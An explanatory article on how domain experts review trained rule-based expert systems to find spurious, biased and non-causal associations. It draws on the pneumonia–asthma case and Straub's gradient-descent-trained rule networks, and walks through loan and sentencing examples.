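# Expert review of learned rule networks before deployment: finding and removing spurious, biased and non-causal associations

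## What is a learned rule network, and why does it pick up wrong associations?

A learned rule network is a decision model made of readable if-then rules, some or all of which a computer has fitted to past cases. A bank might use one to decide on loans, or a hospital to decide which patients to admit. Because people can read the rules, a specialist in the field can review them before the model is used and remove or correct the wrong ones. This review is needed because a rule can closely fit thousands of past cases and still lead to a dangerous decision in the next one.

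### Facts, rules and weights

The idea of storing knowledge as rules comes from expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning. *Expert System Gradient Descent Style Training* (Straub, 2021) traces them to Dendral, which Edward Feigenbaum and Joshua Lederberg introduced in 1965 to form hypotheses in chemistry, and to Mycin, a medical program of the 1970s. Wyatt, a commentator on medical computing, calls the work on Mycin the first detailed case study of a large medical rule-based system that handled uncertainty.

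An expert system stores its knowledge, in the form of facts and rules, separately from the program that applies it. A fact is a named quantity, such as "has a steady job", and a rule links one or more facts to another fact. In the classical form, every fact is either true or false, and a rule makes a third fact true when two others are true. The program scans the rules and applies each one whose conditions hold. In Straub's version, which he trains on data, a fact can take any value from 0 to 1. Each rule has two input facts and gives each a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much it counts. The two weights add up to 1.

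In an invented lending example, an applicant has a value of 0.9 for "long time in the same job" and 0.7 for "salary arrives every month". One rule combines these into "stable income" with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, giving 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.78. A second rule combines "stable income" with "low existing debt", which is 0.5 for this applicant, to give "likely to repay". With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the result is 0.7 × 0.78 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.70. "Stable income" is an intermediate fact, which the model computes from the applicant's data. A rule network is a set of facts and rules joined like this, with the output of one rule feeding another. Multiplying the weights along a path shows how much an input influences the final score. The monthly salary has a weight of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, compared with 0.3 for debt.

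### From written rules to trained ones

Specialists wrote the rules of early expert systems themselves. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues explain in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019) that this approach fell out of favour because a useful system usually needed a very large number of rules, there was no procedure for generating them, and the resulting rule sets were often incomplete and performed poorly. The rules also needed numerical weights. Caruana reported in the 1980s, in *The Automatic Training of Rule Bases that Use Numerical Uncertainty Representations*, that experts were almost universally uncomfortable assigning these numbers, and that most builders ended up adjusting them by hand until the system worked well enough.

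Caruana's remedy was to let a computer search for the weights. He used steepest descent, a form of gradient descent. It measures how the total error on a set of training cases changes when each weight moves slightly, shifts the weights in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. He tried it on about 50 rules, one for each pairing of a feature with a class, and some of the features were irrelevant to the task. Training started once from weights of zero, once from an expert's first estimates, and once from weights that the expert had refined. All three trained systems beat the best hand-set one, and the system that started from the expert's best estimates did best, though the test was small and preliminary. Training can also push a rule's weight to zero, which in effect deletes the rule, so it may remove some of what the expert put in. Caruana thought this had implications for accountability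 and trust in the final system.

In the 1990s Chris Lacher and colleagues trained rule systems that draw conclusions through chains of intermediate facts. *Processes for Automated and Machine Assisted Knowledge Discovery* (Lacher, 2007) describes the method, which Lacher had published in 1992 and later patented. It translates an expert system's human-readable rules into an "expert network" that makes the same inferences. Some nodes of the network stand for concepts and others for logical operations such as AND. Connections into the logical nodes have a fixed weight of 1. Connections into the concept nodes are weighted by the certainty factors of the original rules, which measure how strongly each rule supports its conclusion. Training changes only these certainty factors, using backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks. It calculates the error at the final conclusion and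 passes it backwards through the chain, giving each node a share in proportion to its influence.

Other programs find the rules as well as the weights. A specialist who writes a rule believes it and can usually give a reason for it. In either kind of program, though, a learned rule is in the model because it reduced the error on past cases, which a pattern can do for many reasons.

### Spurious associations, non-causal associations and proxies

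A spurious association is a pattern that holds in the training data but fails where people will use the model. A non-causal association is a link between two facts where changing the first would not change the second. Unlike a spurious association, it is not always a fault. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), describe a model of death risk in pneumonia that gave a lower risk to patients whose blood urea nitrogen, which can indicate kidney trouble, had not been measured. They attribute this to doctors tending not to order the test for patients who look healthy. (The database coded unmeasured and normal values alike as zero, so some of these patients may have tested normal.) Skipping the test does not lower a patient's risk of death, but a missing test may keep predicting lower risk for as long as doctors order the test in the same way.

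Confounding is a common source of both. In machine learning, the term is usually used loosely to mean that a factor outside the model's inputs produces the pattern, so an input wrongly appears responsible for it. A different concern is the proxy, a permitted fact that carries information about a forbidden one, as a postcode can about ethnicity. A lender can remove ethnicity from the inputs and still end up with a model that treats ethnic groups differently, because the postcode has the same effect. Straub argues for readable networks partly because a system can learn correlations that break anti-discrimination law without its developers knowing.

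### The pneumonia case

The standard example of a wrong association found by reading the learned rules comes from the Cost-Effective Health Care project at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1990s. Its researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients had a low risk of dying, so that doctors could treat them at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) puts the average cost of hospital care at 18 to 28 times that of care outside the hospital.

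In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 hospitals in 23 US states. About 11% died. Clinical experts chose 46 facts about each patient, including whether the patient had asthma. The researchers randomly selected 9,847 cases for training, kept the other 4,352 for testing, and built eight models, including a neural network, a rule learner and a logistic regression (a formula that adds up weighted facts and converts the sum into a probability). All eight had error rates within one percentage point of each other.

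The rule learner produced statements that a doctor can understand at a glance. For example, one rule in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) classifies a patient with a systolic blood pressure below 60 as high risk. In the 1997 study, the program generated 738 rules, and a second program selected working sets of 90 to 427 of them.

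One of the learned rules was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule does not appear in either of the 1990s papers, but Caruana, who had worked on the project, described it with colleagues in 2015. The pattern was real, although it looks backwards to a clinician. Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to the intensive care unit, where aggressive treatment worked so well that a smaller share of them died than of pneumonia patients in general. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk on the case, adds a condition that the rule leaves out, which is that asthmatics have less risk only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively. Caruana and colleagues give no figures for intensive care admissions, so readers cannot check how much of the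 difference this treatment explains, though there seems to be no rival explanation.

A model meant to select patients for treatment at home would therefore have selected asthmatics. In the rule system, the mistake was visible as a single rule, which anyone with medical training could object to and delete. The logistic regression had learned the same association as a negative weight on asthma, and changing that weight to zero or a positive number would have corrected it.

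The researchers reasoned that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the neural network had surely found it too. They knew several ways to fix that error, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients or dropping asthma from the inputs, but they worried about what else the network might have learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also receive aggressive care, and the network might have learned to treat pregnancy as protective. Cooper and colleagues had already noted in 1997 that it is difficult to inspect a trained network to see what it has learned. The project went forward with logistic regression.

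Choosing logistic regression over the neural network gave up some accuracy. The usual measure here is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than one who survived; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the 14,199 patients, the neural network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher. On the project's other dataset, which covered 2,287 patients treated in hospital or at home, the gap was wide, 0.86 against 0.77. Cooper and colleagues argued in their 2005 paper on those patients that even small gains in prediction would probably bring significant improvements in the quality and efficiency of care, so researchers should seek the most accurate models possible. This is a serious argument against settling for logistic regression, but it holds only if a model's predictions stay accurate once doctors start acting on them, and asthma was a known case where they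 would not.

By 2015 the trade-off looked less severe. Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients, with the same split into training and test cases, using a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions. Such a model has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one fact raises or lowers the risk, each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts, and g converts between probabilities and the scale on which the terms add up. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, and a person can view each one as a graph. People can therefore review the model in the same way as a rule network, although it isn't one because it has no intermediate facts. It was the most accurate model in the comparison.

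| Model | AUC on the 4,352 test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forests | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.857 |

The asthma pattern appeared again. Caruana and colleagues describe two repairs, which are to set the asthma term to zero or have an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one doesn't change the overall level of predicted risk. They also found two patterns that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, and the researchers suspected that the cause was again earlier and more aggressive care. They chose not to remove these two terms without further investigation, which seems right because they didn't yet have evidence that treatment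 was the cause. They report no score for the model after a repair.

### Why a test on held-back patients misses the error

A hypothetical hospital gives ordinary care to pneumonia patients without asthma, and 10% of them die. It gives intensive care to all pneumonia patients with asthma, and 6% of them die, but 20% would die under ordinary care. A program trained on the hospital's records will learn that asthma goes with lower risk, which is true in those records. If the hospital then sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below 8%, and care at home is as effective as ordinary care, the death rate among patients with asthma will rise from 6% to 20%.

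The reversal does not even need every asthmatic to receive intensive care. If a share s of them receive it, the recorded death rate is

s × 6% + (1 − s) × 20%,

which falls below 10% once s exceeds 10/14, or about 71%. When s is 1, the 20% drops out of the sum altogether. No record contains any trace of it, and collecting more records from the same hospital would only measure the 6% more precisely.

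In this hospital, asthma does lower the death rate, because it leads to better treatment. The link is causal as long as patients with asthma get that treatment. It is still a spurious association for deciding who goes home, because patients who are sent home lose the treatment.

Model builders normally guard against false patterns by testing on cases that the program never saw in training. This catches patterns that arose by chance in the training cases, but it cannot catch the asthma pattern. In a random sample of records held back from the invented hospital's data, the asthmatic patients also had intensive care, so about 6% of them died too, and a model that predicts 6% for them looks perfectly calibrated. The test even gives a worse score to a model that correctly predicts their risk at home, which is what the hospital needs to know. If the score is the average squared difference between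 the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), where lower is better, a prediction of 6% for these patients scores about 0.056, while a prediction of 20%, their true risk at home, scores 0.076. Repairing the asthma term could easily make the 2015 model slightly less accurate on its test patients, but that would not be a reason to reject the repair.

The Pittsburgh test set had this weakness because it was a random 30% of the same hospital records. Repeating the split does not help. Cooper and colleagues made ten more random splits for the neural network and a hundred for another method, but every one contained patients who had received the same pattern of care.

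Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged that a model trained only on admitted patients had learned to predict a low risk of dying in hospital. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues stated their assumption that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. Asthma is a counterexample. The ideal remedy would be to assign patients to home or hospital at random, but the researchers rejected this as unethical because some severely ill people would go home. They proposed instead to randomise the doctors, giving only some of them the model, and to compare how their patients fared. Records of patients treated at home also help, but only for the kinds of patient whom doctors sometimes send home.

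Gennatas and colleagues learned 126 rules from intensive-care records collected at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2008, and asked fifteen clinicians to rate the risk of the patients each rule described. Some of the disputed rules used the ratio of oxygen in a patient's blood to oxygen in the air supplied. The model used that ratio as a proxy for whether the patient had a breathing tube, which the data did not record. Among patients with a high ratio, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with under 5% of those without one.

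When the researchers dropped the rules on which clinicians and records disagreed most, the model's score fell on held-back patients from the same data. Its score rose on a recoded version of the same patients' records and on new patients from 2008 to 2012, until only 53 rules remained. Testing only on the held-back patients would therefore have made the dropped rules look useful. However, all the patients came from one hospital, so a rule that reflected a habit of care its doctors kept up through 2012 would have passed this check too.

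## How is expert review built into a trained expert system?

A test on held-back cases can miss a wrong association, so someone has to read the rules, which is much easier if the builder has planned for it. Jeremy Straub, a computer scientist at North Dakota State University, planned for it in his gradient-descent-trained expert system by having people choose the facts and the rules that link them, while training sets only how much each fact counts. In the first version, from 2021, people had to write every rule before training began. In 2022, Straub proposed starting with an oversized network instead and having a person review what remains after training and pruning (deleting the rules that contribute little to the output).

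### What people fix and what training changes

*Gradient descent training expert system* (Straub, 2021) describes software for building these networks. The user creates each fact and each rule with a typed command that includes a free-text description, such as "stable income". The descriptions are for people to read. Training uses only the numbers, so accidentally swapping two descriptions would not affect it.

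A rule that averages exactly two facts is easy to read but limited in what it can express. Its output always lies between the two inputs. No weight can be negative, so a fact that should count against an applicant has to be reversed, for example from "debt" to "low debt". A reviewer can therefore tell from the names which way each fact pushes the decision. If such a network had learned the asthma pattern, it would contain a path by which "has asthma" raises "safe to treat at home".

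Larger networks are harder to read. A concept with three or more inputs needs several rules, which creates extra intermediate facts that someone has to name. Several rules can also set the same fact, and the software keeps the last value set. A reviewer who approves each rule separately could miss that one overwrites another. The user can look up the value of any fact after a run, so a reviewer can follow a single case through the network step by step. Straub lists six commands in the paper, for creating facts and rules, training, running a case, and setting and looking up values. None deletes a rule, so a reviewer who rejected one would presumably have to define the network again without it.

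Straub (2023), in *Review and assessment of prior work on and future directions*, makes it central to the case for the system that it can learn only within pathways people created or validated, and argues that this ensures it doesn't learn invalid or non-causal associations. Training does stay within those pathways, since it has no way to add a link, but this rules out invalid associations only if people made no mistakes. If someone has approved a rule linking postcode to loan approval, training can use it as freely as any other rule.

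Lacher's expert networks were already training only the strengths of existing rules in the 1990s. Straub compared his system with a different hybrid, in which rough rules supply a neural network's starting weights and training then refines them. He objected that such a network could still learn invalid relationships. He also reported that a Google Scholar search had found no implementations, although Towell and Shavlik had described something very similar three decades earlier in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*. They combined rules about a subject with neural networks, tried the method on problems from molecular biology, and extracted rules from the trained networks that an expert could read. The extracted rules came close to the networks' accuracy, but they were still a translation of the model, whereas Straub's reviewer reads the rules that produce the decision.

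### How training shares out an error

A training case consists of values for one or more input facts and the value that a target fact should have. The program runs the network on the inputs and compares its output with the desired value. It then finds every rule that contributes to the target, either directly or by feeding other rules, and calculates each rule's contribution:

Cᵢ = Wᵢ × ∏ W_R(m,h)

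Here Wᵢ is the relevant weight of rule i. The product multiplies the weights that the rule's output passes through on its way to the target, where m identifies the later rule and h identifies which of its two weights applies. A rule that sets the target directly has no later rules, so its contribution is Wᵢ. If a rule reaches the target by several paths, the program uses only the largest contribution.

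The program measures the error in relative terms, as the gap between the desired value R_P and the network's output R_T, divided by the larger of the two:

ΔR = |R_P − R_T| / max(R_P, R_T)

Each contributing rule then receives a share of this error:

Dᵢ = (Cᵢ / C_Total) × V × ΔR

C_Total is the sum of all the contributions, and V is the velocity, which controls how quickly the weights change. Straub set V to 0.1 in most experiments and tried values from 0.01 to 0.5. The shares add up to 1, so the changes across all the rules add up to V × ΔR.

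This formula gives only the size of each change, and Straub describes the direction in words. The program moves weight towards whichever of a rule's two inputs has the higher value if the output is too low, and towards the lower one if it is too high. Straub calls one such pass an epoch. The program keeps the new weights for the next epoch and the next case.

### Train, prune, review, retrain

The main weakness of the 2021 version is that someone has to write the network. Straub acknowledged that this takes time and a good prior understanding of the subject, whereas a neural network can learn from the data alone. An obvious way around this is to link every fact to every other and let training reduce the unnecessary weights to zero.

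In 2021, Straub tested fully linked networks of up to 11 facts. With 11 facts, the average error was 0.312 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.114 for networks that started with the correct rules, and a batch of 1,000 runs took 69 times as long. Fully linking 11 facts also requires hundreds of rules, which would be a lot for anyone to review. Straub noted that pruning might speed up these networks but would not necessarily fix the ones with large errors. A moderate number of extra rules did much less harm. Adding 50% more rules to networks with 100 correct ones raised the average error after training from 0.083 to 0.090.

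In *Automating the Design and Development of Gradient Descent Trained Expert System Networks*, Straub (2022) proposes a procedure that lies between these two approaches. The builder starts with a network larger and denser than the application needs, trains it, prunes it, has a person review it, and trains it again before use.

Reviewing learned rules takes less work than writing them by hand, because the reviewer only has to judge the links that survive pruning, not think of every link. But while people write rules they already believe, a reviewer has to find reasons to reject rules that already fit the data. Pruning comes before the review, so the reviewer has fewer rules to read but may never see a useful rule that pruning removed. Retraining comes after the review, so the final model doesn't have the weights that the reviewer saw. A second, shorter review of the retrained weights would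 deal with this, but Straub's list of steps doesn't include one.

It is less clear what the reviewer does. In the paper's abstract, Straub calls the review manual but does not specify who carries it out, what they look for, or whether they can add rules as well as remove them. The NDSU Research Foundation offers the technology for licensing on a page titled *Gradient Descent Training for Defensible Artificial Intelligence*, which lists a pending US patent application (US 2023/0281452 A1). The foundation advertises "human-approved rules and facts" and reduced legal risk there, but does not explain how a person approves a rule. The best clue is Straub's 2021 argument that a network should contain only logically valid connections with defined meanings. Presumably the reviewer has to work out what each surviving rule means, then delete or correct the ones that make no sense.

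Straub reports that the procedure achieved errors as low as 3.9% on average, with a median of 1.2%. These are the best figures from several types of network under several conditions. He does not mention in the abstract whether a human expert reviewed any of these networks. In the 2021 tests he used randomly generated networks, whose facts have no meaning. If he did the same in 2022, an expert would have had nothing to judge. The 3.9% figure is some evidence that training and pruning can bring an oversized network to a low error, but it does not show that a reviewer can spot the wrong rules.

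### A loan network, reviewed and retrained

Suppose a bank has trained and pruned a network, and two rules remain. The first combines "stable income" and "low debt", with equal weights, into "ability to repay". An applicant has values of 0.8 and 0.4 for these facts, so the result is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60.

The second rule combines "ability to repay" with a score for the applicant's postcode, which is 0.9, to give an approval score of

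0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Pruning by contribution would not have caught the postcode. It has a weight of 0.4 in the final score, while income and debt each have 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the postcode is the most influential input in the network. A reviewer who knows lending would object that a postcode describes the applicant's neighbours and may act as a proxy for ethnicity. The reviewer replaces it with the applicant's repayment record, which is 0.5, and resets both weights in the second rule to 0.5. The approval score becomes

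0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55.

If the bank approves everyone who scores at least 0.65, this edit alone turns an approval into a refusal.

The second round of training in Straub's procedure adjusts the equal weights, so experts don't have to get them right. Caruana found that experts were uncomfortable setting such numbers. Suppose the training data give this applicant a desired score of 0.60, and the velocity is 0.1. The relative error is 0.05 / 0.60, or about 0.083. The second rule sets the approval score directly, so its contribution is 0.5. The first rule's output passes through the weight on "ability to repay", so its contribution is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The total is 0.75.

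| Rule | Contribution | Change in each weight | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to repay and repayment record | 0.50 | 0.0056 | 0.5056 and 0.4944 |
| Stable income and low debt | 0.25 | 0.0028 | 0.5028 and 0.4972 |

The score was too low, so each rule now gives slightly more weight to its higher-valued input. "Ability to repay" rises to 0.6011 and the approval score rises from 0.5500 to 0.5511. One step closes about 2% of the gap, so training takes many steps.

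Straub describes the method as inspired by gradient descent, but this example shows a difference between the two. Moving a little weight from debt to income raises the approval score by 0.2 times the amount moved, because the two facts differ by 0.4 and the second rule halves the effect. Moving weight from the repayment record to ability to repay raises the score by only 0.1 times the amount, because those facts differ by 0.1. Exact gradient descent would therefore change the income-and-debt rule twice as much as the other rule. The published formula does the opposite, because it includes each rule's contribution but not the difference between the rule's inputs. Both methods reduce the error here, but reviewers should be careful about treating a trained weight as a measure of how much a fact matters, since the formula tends to make the largest changes to rules close to the decision.

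### Low error with half the rules wrong

Straub's 2021 simulations tested how much the accuracy of a trained network depends on having the right rules. For each run, he generated a random network of 100 facts and 100 rules as the truth. He then copied it, reset the copy's weights, and trained the copy for 100 epochs to match the truth network's output for one target fact. In some conditions, before training, he changed a share of the copy's rules, and in one he replaced all of them at random. He ran each condition 1,000 times and left out runs that could not reach the target fact or that finished immediately. He measured error as the absolute difference between the two networks' outputs.

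| Rules in the trained network | Mean error | Median error | Runs with error below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.083 | 0.050 | 70% |
| 10% wrong | 0.080 | 0.051 | 72% |
| 25% wrong | 0.087 | 0.048 | 71% |
| 50% wrong | 0.084 | 0.049 | 68% |
| All random | 0.226 | 0.201 | 29% |

Networks with half their rules wrong had practically the same error as networks with every rule right. Straub interprets this as robustness, since small mistakes in building a network, whether by a person or by some future automated method, may often have little effect on its accuracy. It also means that reviewers cannot rely on a low error to show that the rules are correct.

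The loan network shows how this can happen. Suppose the postcode is still in the second rule and the desired score is 0.60. If training gives income a weight of 0.25 and debt 0.75, "ability to repay" falls to 0.5. With weights of 0.75 on ability to repay and 0.25 on the postcode, the approval score is

0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.60.

The error is zero, but a quarter of the decision still depends on the postcode. "Ability to repay" has fallen from 0.60 to 0.50 to compensate, so its name may no longer be accurate. Straub suspects that training also compensated for the wrong rules in his simulations, which may have left the weights and intermediate facts quite different from those in the truth network.

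One remedy is to give intermediate facts their own training targets, which Straub's software allows. If the bank had an independent measure of ability to repay, training towards it would discourage this kind of shift. However, Straub warns that collecting data for many parts of a network may be highly impractical.

Wrong rules also escaped notice when Straub used more varied training. In the narrower test, he trained each network on a single set of fact values, and many different networks can easily match a single number. In *Assessment of Gradient Descent Trained Rule-Fact Network Expert System Multi-Path Training Technique Performance*, Straub (2021) trained networks on many different target facts, once with fixed fact values and once with new random values in each epoch. The networks with correct rules had mean errors of 0.058 and 0.059 in the two versions. Those with half their rules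 wrong had 0.060 and 0.054, and the random ones had 0.178 and 0.170.

Compensation during training may only partly explain this robustness. In the original simulations, networks with half their rules wrong had a mean error of 0.091 after one epoch, compared with 0.090 for the correct ones. One epoch at a velocity of 0.1 changes the weights very little, as the loan example shows, so training had little chance to compensate. Perhaps many of the changed rules had little or no effect on the target fact. Straub does not specify how the changed rules differed from the originals, but if they had been as bad as random ones, the error would probably have fallen between those of the correct and random networks. It is therefore hard to know how much of the robustness would carry over to a bank's network, where the one false rule might lead directly to the decision. Straub lists the effect of such errors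 in real applications as a key area for future study.

The simulations also show that correct rules do not guarantee a low error. About 30% of the networks with the right structure were still off by more than 0.1 after 100 epochs, and their average error was 0.192. More training widened the gap between good and bad runs. After 1,000 epochs, the average error in the bad runs had risen to 0.227, while in the good runs it had fallen from 0.036 to 0.023. Straub attributes this to local minima, which are weight settings where every small change makes the error worse even though much better settings exist elsewhere. A reviewer can't conclude from a large error that a rule is wrong, because the weights may be stuck in a local minimum.

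### Networks for sentencing and patents

Randomly generated rules are enough for a simulation, but a network used for real decisions needs meaningful rules. Brown, Pezewski and Straub (2021) applied the method to two legal subjects in *Determining sentencing recommendations and patentability using a machine learning trained expert system*. The first network would advise US federal judges on criminal sentences, to make them more consistent. The second could help the US Patent and Trademark Office automate its assessment of whether an invention qualifies for a patent.

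The sentencing network in Straub's software paper has rules that follow the federal sentencing guidelines and weights trained on the US Sentencing Commission's data. The user enters the key facts of an offence, and the network recommends a sentence. Straub wants the network to reflect how judges typically use their discretion within the guidelines, which the guidelines alone can't provide.

This is a promising subject for expert review because a lawyer can compare the rules with the published guidelines. The weights are harder to check because they reflect judges' past decisions, including any improper ones. The network also uses the offender's characteristics, and employment history, for example, could correlate with race. If judges treated employment history too harshly in past sentences, training could copy that harshness into its weight without adding any links, and a reviewer who compared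 only the links with the guidelines would approve the network.

The team planned to take the patent network's rules from a handbook for patent examiners and to train the network on application records and a dataset the Patent Office had curated. The handbook Straub cites covers the patent classification system, which sorts inventions by subject. It therefore seems a less direct source for rules about patentability than the guidelines are for rules about sentencing, so an examiner reviewing the network would probably have more gaps to fill.

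Straub mentions two further projects, one for identifying phishing links and one for identifying deceptive online content. Both reuse data from earlier neural-network projects to try to get similar results from smaller networks that people can read. These subjects have no official rulebook like the sentencing guidelines, so a review would depend much more on the expert's own judgement. In describing the four projects, Straub does not mention any outside specialist, such as a judge or patent examiner, reviewing a network.

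### Networks drafted by generative AI

In *Development of an Adaptive Multi-Domain Artificial Intelligence System Built using Machine Learning*, Straub (2024) proposes using generative AI to draft both the rule network and its training data. The generative system can work from available documents or from what it learned in its own training. Straub's method then adjusts the weights. He presents this as a small step towards artificial general intelligence, an AI that could learn about an unfamiliar subject and reason about it as a person can, but he accepts that his system does not meet the usual standards for one.

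The proposal would remove much of the labour that held back the 2021 version and would provide readable descriptions of the facts and rules. But if the rules and the training data come from the same source, both can contain the same mistake. A generative system that wrongly associates certain neighbourhoods with unpaid loans could write a rule linking postcode to approval, and also generate applicants whose postcodes predict repayment. The rule would then fit the data very well. If the network were trained on the bank's own records instead, a rule with no basis in fact might show up as an error. A reviewer of a generated network should therefore check where the training cases came from as well as reading the rules, and retrain on real records where the bank has them.

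Another extension would increase the harm done by a wrong rule that reviewers miss. *Implementation and Evaluation of a Gradient Descent-Trained Defensible Blackboard Architecture System* (2024) adds the training method to the Blackboard Architecture, which is related to expert systems but can carry out actions as well as draw conclusions. In a lending system of this kind, the postcode rule could trigger a refusal letter before anyone at the bank had looked at the score.

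## How does an expert name the intermediate facts, and when is a name false?

A reviewer judges a rule by what its facts mean. A lender can assess the claim that stable income improves the ability to repay, but not the claim that fact 17 raises fact 23. The inputs and the decision usually have names already, so the intermediate facts are the hard ones to name. Either an expert names them before training, or a program creates them and the expert has to work out what each one stands for.

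### Naming before training or after it

In Straub's 2021 system, the builder names the facts before training, so each name describes what the builder intended, which may not match the trained fact. In the sentencing network, Brown and colleagues gave several intermediate facts no descriptive name, only the label "process", because those facts exist just to combine others.

When a program creates its own intermediate facts, as an ordinary neural network does, the expert names them after training. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes how Saito and Nakano avoided this step with a diagnostic network. They extracted rules that ran directly from inputs to outputs, because they had no theory of the subject to supply names for anything in between. Even with a limit of four conditions per rule, they got more than 400 rules for one of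 the network's 23 outputs. Intermediate facts are worth naming because they reduce the number of rules.

Straub's 2022 procedure, which prunes an oversized network, probably needs some of both. Even if the builder names every fact at the start, what a fact computes depends on which links remain, so the reviewer has to check each name again after pruning.

### Testing a name on cases

Suppose a bank's network contains an unnamed fact with the value

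0.6 × "salary arrives every month" + 0.4 × postcode score.

A reviewer can name an intermediate fact most quickly by reading its rule. The salary has the larger weight, so the reviewer might try the name "stable income". In a deeper network, the reviewer would trace the paths back to the inputs.

The reviewer next looks at some applicants for whom the fact is high and some for whom it is low. If people with regular salaries mostly live in high-scoring postcodes, nearly everyone in the high group will have a regular salary, and the name will seem to fit. The reviewer can then predict whether the fact will be high or low for ten new applicants, writing down the predictions before looking at the values. If the fact is high for half of them, someone guessing at random would get nine or more right only about 1% of the time.

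The name "stable income" could also pass this test, because salary and postcode are correlated among the new applicants as well. The reviewer needs to compare applicants who have a high value for salary and a low one for postcode with applicants who have the reverse. An applicant with 0.8 for salary and 0.1 for postcode gets 0.52, as does one with 0.2 for salary and 1.0 for postcode. The fact does not measure stable income if it gives these two applicants the same value despite their different salaries.

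Changing one input at a time gives the clearest answer. If the reviewer keeps the salary fixed and raises the postcode score from 0.1 to 0.9, the fact's value rises by 0.32, although moving house doesn't make anyone's income more stable. This test is easy in a rule network because the reviewer can run it on an invented applicant. But it only shows how the model behaves. To find out whether "stable income" describes real applicants, the bank would have to compare the fact with something it can measure, such as how much each person's income varied over the following year.

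### How training changes what a fact means

Training a network to match past decisions leaves its intermediate facts partly undetermined. Suppose the approval score is 0.7 times the fact above plus 0.3 times "low debt". Multiplied out, this is

0.42 × salary + 0.28 × postcode + 0.30 × low debt.

Another network could first combine salary and low debt, with weights of about 0.583 and 0.417, and then combine the result with the postcode, with weights of 0.72 and 0.28. The two networks give every applicant the same score, so a lender can't choose between them by testing their accuracy. But the lender could fairly call the second network's intermediate fact "ability to repay", while the first network's intermediate fact has no good name.

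A name that was right at first can also become false. In the earlier loan example, this may have happened to "ability to repay" when training made it compensate for the postcode. Straub suspected similar compensation in his simulations but did not compare the intermediate facts with their true values, so the extent of the compensation is unknown.

Towell and Shavlik faced the same problem when they put rules into a neural network, trained it, and read the rules out again. In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, they turned each fact into a unit of the network. A condition that must hold gets a weight of 4, and a condition that must not hold gets −4. The unit's threshold is 4 × (P − ½), where P is the number of conditions that must hold. For a rule with three such conditions, the threshold is 10. If all three hold, the total is 12 and the unit's output is about 0.88. If one fails,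 the total is 8 and the output drops to about 0.12. The network therefore starts out behaving like the rules. The program then adds links with weights close to zero between neighbouring levels, and training can strengthen them. A fact's meaning can therefore change more than in Straub's system, where the links are fixed.

One of their tests was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where the cell's machinery attaches to start reading a gene. The original rules, taken from the biological literature, required "contact" at two sites, about 35 and 10 letters before the start of the gene, and a suitable "conformation", meaning the twist of the DNA. The rules were so strict that they rejected all 106 examples, including the 53 promoters.

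After training, the rules for the two contact sites still referred to the same stretches of DNA, but they now accepted partial matches and treated certain letters as evidence against a promoter. The names "minus 35" and "minus 10" were therefore still reasonable, though their definitions had changed. "Conformation" no longer appeared in the rules. Another rule-learning program, EITHER, also dropped it, which suggests that the cause was the data rather than the extraction method.

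Towell and Shavlik concluded from inspecting their trained networks that meanings "usually are quite stable", but they did not report a measure of how far the meanings had moved. Their extraction method also depends on meanings surviving training, because it attaches the original names to the new rules. They acknowledged that this can fail, and recommended that a system at least flag facts whose meaning has shifted a lot. A reviewer could do this for a rule network by comparing each intermediate fact's values on a fixed set of cases before and after training.

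They also found that large shifts can occur when the original rules lack a term that the decision needs. Training then changes the meaning of an existing term to make up for the missing one. For example, if repayment depends heavily on family support and the bank's network has no fact for it, "stable income" may come to stand partly for family support. Adding spare units lets training store the missing information there instead, but those units have no names.

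A reviewer who reads the extracted rules instead of the network could also easily miss network mistakes that the rules don't reproduce. On the promoter training examples, the rules agreed with the network 99% of the time overall, but only 10% of the time when the network was wrong. On a second DNA problem, the figures were 93% and 31%. The low figures may rest on few cases, since the networks had learned these examples well.

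Builders can also limit the shift during training. Towell and Shavlik held some units fixed because they were definitions, such as the unit for "C or T" at a given position in the DNA. They also describe an optional penalty for moving weights away from their starting values:

λ × Σ (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)² / (1 + (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²)

Here wᵢ is a weight, wᵢ⁰ is its starting value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving one weight by 3 adds 0.9λ to the penalty, while moving three weights by 1 each adds 1.5λ. The penalty therefore favours a few large changes over many moderate ones, which should make a reviewer's job easier. They did not use this penalty in that paper's experiments, but noted that it had helped in other work.

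### Concept leakage

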